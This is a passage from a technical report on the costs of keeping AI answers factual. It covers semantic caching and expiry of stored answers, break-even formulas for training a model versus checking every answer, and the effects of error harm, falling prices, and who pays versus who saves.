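Even with a 1% error limit, about one in ten stored answers to web searches went to the wrong question, because there were so few hits. Human reviewers were also stricter than the labels behind these figures. A fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 gave higher hit rates on both sets, 23% and 66%, but exceeded even a 2% error limit on each.

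The web-search result is probably closer to a service's real traffic, since the chatbot set includes paraphrases written by a language model. In the search set, 30% of queries had no match, so no cache could have answered them. But when at least 20 queries had the same meaning, a cache could have reused an answer for 96% of them.

If the illustrative deployment checked every answer, a 6.9% hit rate would avoid about 6,900 of its assumed 100,000 daily checks and save $344 a day. It would also produce about 660 wrong matches a day, so the saving is worthwhile only if each wrong match costs less than about $0.52.

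### When stored answers expire

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* estimates how long a cache can keep three kinds of material: finished answers, lists of search results and web pages. Its cache, FreshCache, accepts a 10% risk that an answer is out of date, 20% for a list and 35% for a page. The risk is:

1 − 2^(−m × age ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time in which half of the relevant pages change, and m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists and 1 for pages. With the paper's half-lives of 22 days, 16 days, 15 hours and 3 hours, the formula gives these expiry times:

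| Type of question | Answer | List of search results | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 14 days |
| Changes over weeks or months | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Changes within days | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Changes within hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |

FreshCache never stores live data such as traffic reports. Its other expiry times are probably too short, because pages often change without affecting the answer. A small model judged that only 34.3% of 396 detected page changes affected the answer. An operator can instead base expiry times on how often answers change. To keep the risk of serving an outdated answer below 1%, it could store an answer that changes every five years on average for about 18 days, and one that changes every 150 days for about a day and a half.

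The paper reports that FreshCache avoided 97% to 98% of searches over a day, but the researchers had expanded 8,072 questions to 31,201 by adding paraphrases, so about three quarters of the queries were repeats by design. They also tested 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of two iPhone models. Matching on similarity alone accepted all 20 wrong matches, and a rule that compares the names in the questions blocked 15 of them.

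Storing search results or pages is safer than storing answers, because the model rereads the evidence for each new question and can detect when the evidence doesn't fit. The operator saves the search fee but still pays for the model. In the earlier estimate, retrieving first costs 0.65 cents, and the search fee is less than 0.1 cents of that, so most of the cost would remain. Stored evidence saves more on full checks, where a long answer can need dozens of searches.

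## Computing the break-even volume

Checking every answer costs the operator c per query, so N queries cost c × N. Training first costs F before any user asks a question. Each query then adds a, the extra cost of running the trained model and its gate, and the operator still pays for a check on a share s of the queries. The two totals are:

checking every answer = c × N

training first = F + (a + s × c) × N

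Setting the totals equal and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

N* = F ÷ ((1 − s) × c − a)

The denominator is the saving per query, which is the price of the checks the operator no longer runs minus the new running costs.

In the illustrative deployment, F is $20,000, c is $0.05 and the operator handles 100,000 factual queries a day. Suppose also that the operator still checks 40% of the answers and that a is $0.005, which would roughly cover the extra reasoning that Meta's trained model generates (0.2 cents by the earlier estimate) and a large model as the gate (0.25 cents). Skipping 60% of the checks saves 3 cents per query, or 2.5 cents after subtracting a. The operator recovers the $20,000 after 800,000 queries, or eight days.

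Dividing the second total by N gives the average cost of a query, F ÷ N + a + s × c. The average is 22.5 cents after the first day, 5 cents at the break-even volume and 2.7 cents after 100 days, but it can't fall below a + s × c, which is 2.5 cents. For a very busy service, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether a + s × c is less than c.

If training changes the length of the answers, each remaining check costs a different amount, c′, and the saving per query becomes c − s × c′ − a. Training can then pay for itself even if the operator still checks every answer. By the earlier estimate, Binary RAR cut the cost of checking a biography from 33 cents to 15. If the trained model costs no more to run, the operator saves 18 cents per biography and recovers $20,000 after about 111,000 biographies.

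### When the error rates differ

The formula so far is fair only if the same number of wrong answers reach users either way. If the numbers differ, the harm belongs in the saving per query:

N* = F ÷ ((1 − s) × c − a − e × h)

Here e is the number of extra wrong answers per query that reach users after training, compared with checking everything, and h is the harm from each one, in dollars. If the saving per query is zero or negative, training never repays its cost as a replacement for checking.

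Suppose training with partial checking lets through 2 more wrong answers per 100 queries. If each does $1 of harm, the harm averages 2 cents per query. The saving then falls from 2.5 cents to half a cent per query, and the break-even volume rises to 4 million queries, or 40 days. If each does $1.25 of harm, the saving is zero and training doesn't break even at any volume.

The 1,000-answer example in the previous section gives a smaller gap. Checking all of the original model's answers left 10 errors, while training with a gate left 22, a difference of 1.2 errors per 100 answers. If the gate flags 30% of the answers and each error costs $1, training repays its cost after about 1.1 million queries.

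Training can also leave fewer errors than checking every answer if the check is weak. A check that catches 64 of 100 wrong answers leaves 36. Suppose training prevents 60 of the 100 and the gate sends half of the remaining 40 to the same check. About 27 errors then reach users. If the original 100 errors come from 1,000 answers and each error that reaches users costs $1, the avoided harm adds almost a cent to the saving per query. This lowers the break-even volume in the main example from 800,000 to about 590,000.

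A formula from Liang and Kawaguchi helps with estimating e. They worked out when revising an answer once more is worth the computing it uses. The change in accuracy from a revision is:

(share of answers wrong × chance of repairing one) − (share right × chance of spoiling one)

The same expression applies to the faulty check described earlier, which repairs 90% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If the original model is right 90% of the time, checking every answer raises accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. If training raises the model's accuracy to 96%, checking every answer lowers it by 1.2 points. Liang and Kawaguchi saw a small dip of this kind when a model revised its answers to reasoning questions. Its success rate rose from 60.3% with no revision to 68.1% after two rounds, fell to 67.3% after three and reached 68.8% after four.

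The calculation should also account for abstentions. If the operator sends them to retrieval, s already includes their cost. If users receive "I don't know" instead, the operator can subtract the cost of leaving them without an answer from the saving per query. If ten of every 100 queries end this way, at $0.10 each, the saving would fall from 2.5 cents to 1.5 cents, and the break-even volume would rise to about 1.3 million queries.

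### Which input matters most

The table starts from the main example, which breaks even at 800,000 queries, and changes one input at a time. It leaves out any difference in errors.

| Input | Break-even if the input halves | Break-even if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost, $20,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| Check cost, $0.05 | 2 million | 364,000 |
| Escalation share, 40% | 571,000 | 4 million |
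| Added running cost, $0.005 | 727,000 | 1 million |

Halving the check cost more than doubles the break-even volume, because the added running cost stays the same. Doubling the escalation share multiplies the volume by five, because most of the saving disappears.

The check cost is also the input that varies most in practice. The earlier estimates for the Meta design ranged from $5,500 for a single training run to $20,500 for five, less than a fourfold difference. The alternatives to training ranged from 0.65 cents per query for retrieving documents first to $1.76 for a VeriScore check with expensive tokens, about 270 times as much. At $1.76, training would repay its cost after about 19,000 queries. At 0.65 cents, dropping 60% of the retrievals would save 0.39 cents per query, less than the half cent of added running costs, so training would never repay its cost. An operator should therefore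 decide which alternative it would use without training before it refines any other number.

When errors are costly, small changes in any input can greatly change the break-even volume. With 2 extra errors per 100 queries at $1 each, the saving is only half a cent per query, and the break-even volume is 4 million queries. It rises to 6.7 million if the escalation share rises from 40% to 44%, or to 10 million if the check cost instead falls by 10%.

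The extra errors are also hard to measure precisely. If an operator compares the two arrangements on 1,500 queries and finds 2 extra errors per 100, the margin of error is at least 0.7 points either way. Training repays its cost after about 1.7 million queries at the low end of that range and never does at the high end. The operator could enlarge the sample, but if the answer still depends on fractions of a percentage point, the cost difference is probably too small to base the choice on.

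### If prices keep falling

The operator pays for training at today's prices, but most of the savings come later. If checks are cheaper by then, each check avoided saves less money.

Suppose all unit costs fall tenfold a year at a steady rate. If training saves S dollars a year at today's prices, it saves at a rate of S × 10^(−t) after t years. Adding up all future savings gives:

S ÷ ln 10, or about S ÷ 2.3

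This is the most training can save in total, even if the service runs forever, and half of that saving comes in the first 110 days.

At 1,000 queries a day, the 2.5-cent saving is worth $9,125 a year, so the cap is about $4,000. The operator would never recover $20,000, although at constant prices it would do so in 800 days. More generally, if prices fall by a factor of g each year, the payback time in years is:

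−ln(1 − F × ln g ÷ S) ÷ ln g

If F × ln g is at least S, the operator never recovers its money. The table applies this to the main example at different levels of traffic.

| Factual queries a day | Constant prices | Prices fall threefold a year | Prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 80 days | 92 days | 111 days |
| 5,000 | 160 days | 218 days | Never |
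| 1,000 | 800 days | Never | Never |

Falling prices hardly affect a busy service, because it recovers the cost of training before they have moved much. Waiting for training to become cheaper doesn't help a quiet service. If the prices of training and checks both fall tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the break-even volume. Growth in traffic does help, and tenfold growth a year would cancel out the fall in prices.

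The harm from a wrong answer doesn't fall with the price of tokens. Suppose training lets through one extra error per 100 queries and each error costs $1, so the extra errors cost a cent per query. At first, the 2.5-cent saving more than covers this. If token prices fall tenfold a year, the saving drops below a cent after about 145 days. From then on, the operator would do better to go back to checking every answer, even though it has already paid for the training.

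Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year, but Zhu presented evidence in August 2026 that the cost per completed task may have stopped falling. Both could be right, because a newer model with tokens at a tenth of the price saves nothing if it uses ten times as many on the task. An operator's costs might therefore fall quickly if it is satisfied with its present verifier, but change little if it keeps moving to newer ones.

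A tenfold fall in every cost is an extreme assumption because search fees and salaries don't follow token prices. Search fees already make up a large part of the bill when tokens are cheap. The best evidence for a particular service is its own record of what a full check has cost over the past year or two.

### Published break-even sums

Three published calculations use the same arithmetic for other tasks. Their break-even volumes don't apply to factuality training, but a calculation about fact checks could easily leave out the same costs and benefits that these three leave out.

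Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do machine-learning engineering, such as editing code to make an image classifier more accurate. To find when this became cheaper than using a much larger model without further training, they divided the cost of preparation by the saving per run. Preparation cost $322.81, made up of $214.47 for sample runs by GPT-4o-mini, $79.20 for supervised fine-tuning and $29.14 for reinforcement learning. The savings covered this cost after 1,518 to 4,262 runs, depending on the larger model and the software around it, which implies a saving of about 8 to 21 cents per run.

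The $214.47 is the API bill for 10,000 sample runs. It appears to leave out the cost of the machines that executed the code, which could take up to 30 minutes per run. If the average run used three minutes of a chip at the assumed $3 an hour, those machines would have cost $1,500. The total would then be more than five times as high, and the break-even range would become about 8,600 to 24,000 runs.

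The calculation also ignores differences in quality. The trained model improved its starting programs by an average of 16.4%, while GPT-5 improved them by 18.1% to 21.0%. Compared with the best GPT-5 setup, the trained model saves about 17 cents per run but gives up about 4.6 points of improvement. If a point is worth more than about 4 cents to the user, the training never repays its cost. Against DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 6.8% to 13.1%, the calculation understates the trained model's advantage, because the trained model was better as well as cheaper.

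In *AtlasNav*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared a collection of documents rather than a model. They mapped about 100,000 documents so that a search agent would need fewer steps to decide where to look. The preparation they counted cost 127.68 yuan. With a DeepSeek model, the average question cost 0.63 yuan with the map, 0.90 with the strongest earlier method and 1.48 with an agent that searched the raw files. The map therefore repaid its cost after 469 questions compared with the earlier method, and after 151 compared with the raw-file agent.

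Guo and colleagues warn that this figure does not include everything needed to build the map. It covers the embeddings of the documents and of some training questions, but not the language model that wrote those questions. They designed the map for collections that change slowly. A changing collection might need a new map, which would restart the count.

The savings also varied widely between questions. The median question cost 0.187 yuan with the map and 0.195 with the earlier method, so most of the saving came from a small number of very expensive searches. An operator whose users mostly ask easy questions might need far more than 469 questions to break even. The average saving also depended on the model: it was 30% with DeepSeek but only 0.62% with MiMo-V2.5. However, the calculation leaves out the map's improvement in accuracy, from 84.6% to 92.1%. If each avoided error were worth 1 yuan,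 the break-even volume would fall from 469 to 368.

Liang and Kawaguchi estimated that their system for deciding when to use more computing on a problem would save enough to offset its preparation after about 3,000 to 20,000 queries, depending on which fixed policy it replaces. The estimate assumes that the model and prompts stay the same, since changing either means fitting the system again. A service with 100,000 queries a day would reach 20,000 within five hours. One with 100 queries a day would need between 30 and 200 days to break even, and its developers might well change a prompt before then.

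### Three deployments

The inputs below are assumed round numbers for three imaginary services. The specialist tool gives long answers to professionals, so each check costs $0.37, the earlier estimate for VeriScore at mid-range token prices. The news service sends every question about recent events to a full check.

| | Mass-market assistant | Specialist tool | News service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual queries a day | 1,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 |
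| Upfront cost | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Check cost | $0.05 | $0.37 | $0.05 |
| Escalation share | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Added running cost | $0.005 | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Extra errors per 100 queries | 1, at $0.50 each | 0.5, at $20 each | None |
| Saving per query | $0.025 | $0.043 | $0.005 |
| Break-even volume | 2 million | 465,000 | 4 million |
| Time to break even | 2 days | 930 days | 80 days |

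The assistant has so many users that the $50,000 training cost hardly matters. Over a year, it comes to about a hundredth of a cent per query. Whether training saves money depends on whether the assistant would otherwise have checked every answer. If it would only have retrieved documents first, at 0.65 cents per query, dropping 70% of the retrievals saves less than the half cent of added running costs. Training then loses money on every query, so the loss grows with the number of users. If the operator made the gate cheaper, cutting the added running costs to 0.1 cents per query with no extra errors, training would repay its cost in about two weeks.

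The specialist tool would take 930 days to break even, much longer than the roughly five months between versions of a large model. Even with no extra errors, breaking even would take 280 days. If prices fell tenfold a year, the operator could save at most about $11,300 in total and would never recover the $20,000. If each extra error cost more than $28.60, the operator would not recover the money even at constant prices. Checking every answer costs only $185 a day, and the tool's users are the people most likely to act on a wrong answer. This operator should keep checking everything, or look for a model that someone else has already trained for factuality.

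The news service could break even in 80 days, but only if it doesn't have to retrain the model before then. If it retrained every month, it would answer 1.5 million queries between training runs, and it needs 4 million to break even. It could do better by sorting questions before they reach the trained model. Suppose a simple rule that costs almost nothing to run sends questions about recent events straight to a full check, and the trained model answers only the 20% of questions about background facts. The service would then pay the added running costs on only those questions. The saving would rise to 0.9 cents per query, and the service would recover the cost of training in 44 days. Background facts also change slowly, so the service could retrain less often.

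### Common mistakes

Counting every message as a factual query can greatly understate the time to break even. If only 24% of 100,000 daily messages need a fact check, as the ChatGPT usage figures suggest, the main example takes 33 days to break even instead of eight. If the added running costs also apply to every message, it takes 91 days, because the average saving on checks is 0.72 cents per message and the added running cost is half a cent, leaving a net saving of 0.22 cents.

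A method can appear to save tokens only because it is compared with one that uses even more. Wang and colleagues tested HippoRAG 2, which first has a language model build a graph of the facts in the documents, on the files of a fictional company. For the smallest collection, building the graph took 7.5 million tokens, and each question then took about 6,500. After about 34 questions, HippoRAG 2 has used fewer tokens in total than the file-searching agent. Its total never falls below BM25's, because BM25 used fewer tokens per question and needed no language model to build its index. HippoRAG 2 also scored lower than BM25, at 66.2 compared with 74.7.

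Comparing options with unequal accuracy is just as misleading. The file-searching agent also scored higher than the graph, so part of the graph's apparent saving came from giving worse answers. The four-day estimate for the illustrative deployment also ignores a difference in accuracy. In the 1,000-answer example, the unchecked trained model would leave 40 errors, compared with 10 when the operator checked every answer from the original model. Those 3 extra errors per 100 answers would cancel the 5 cents saved per answer if each error cost about $1.67.

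A calculation that leaves out retraining can be accurate for the first month but wrong over a year. If answers go stale at the assumed rate of 0.02% a day, the gate catches none of the stale ones, and each costs $1, the main example still breaks even after just over eight days because few answers have changed by then. By day 125, stale answers cost 2.5 cents per query, as much as the operator saves. The total gain peaks that day at about $136,000 and then shrinks. By day 242, the gain is gone, and the operator would have been better off checking every answer from the start. An estimate of savings for the whole year therefore needs to include the cost of retraining at the interval worked out earlier.

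### When one company pays and another saves

The calculation so far assumes that the organization that pays for the training also saves on the checks. Often, though, a developer trains the model and its customers run the checks. Suppose 100 customers each send 1,000 factual queries a day to the same model. Together they send 100,000 a day, as in the illustrative deployment, so their combined savings would cover the cost of training in eight days. A single customer that paid for the training itself would need 800 days to recover the cost.

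The developer is in the best position to train the model, but it receives none of the savings unless it charges for them. If it charged half a cent more per query, it would recover its $20,000 after 4 million queries, or 40 days, and customers would keep the other 2 cents of the saving. This would work only if customers believed that the model had improved. If only a quarter of them reduced their checks, the total saving would fall by three quarters, and the others would have no reason to pay the higher price. So publishing error rates measured by an independent tester could be worth more to the developer than a small further gain in accuracy.

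The incentives are weaker if the developer also sells search or fact checks, because it loses a sale each time a customer drops a check. A customer choosing a model should compare the full cost of an acceptable answer, including the checks the customer runs, because the model with the lowest price per token may need the most checking.
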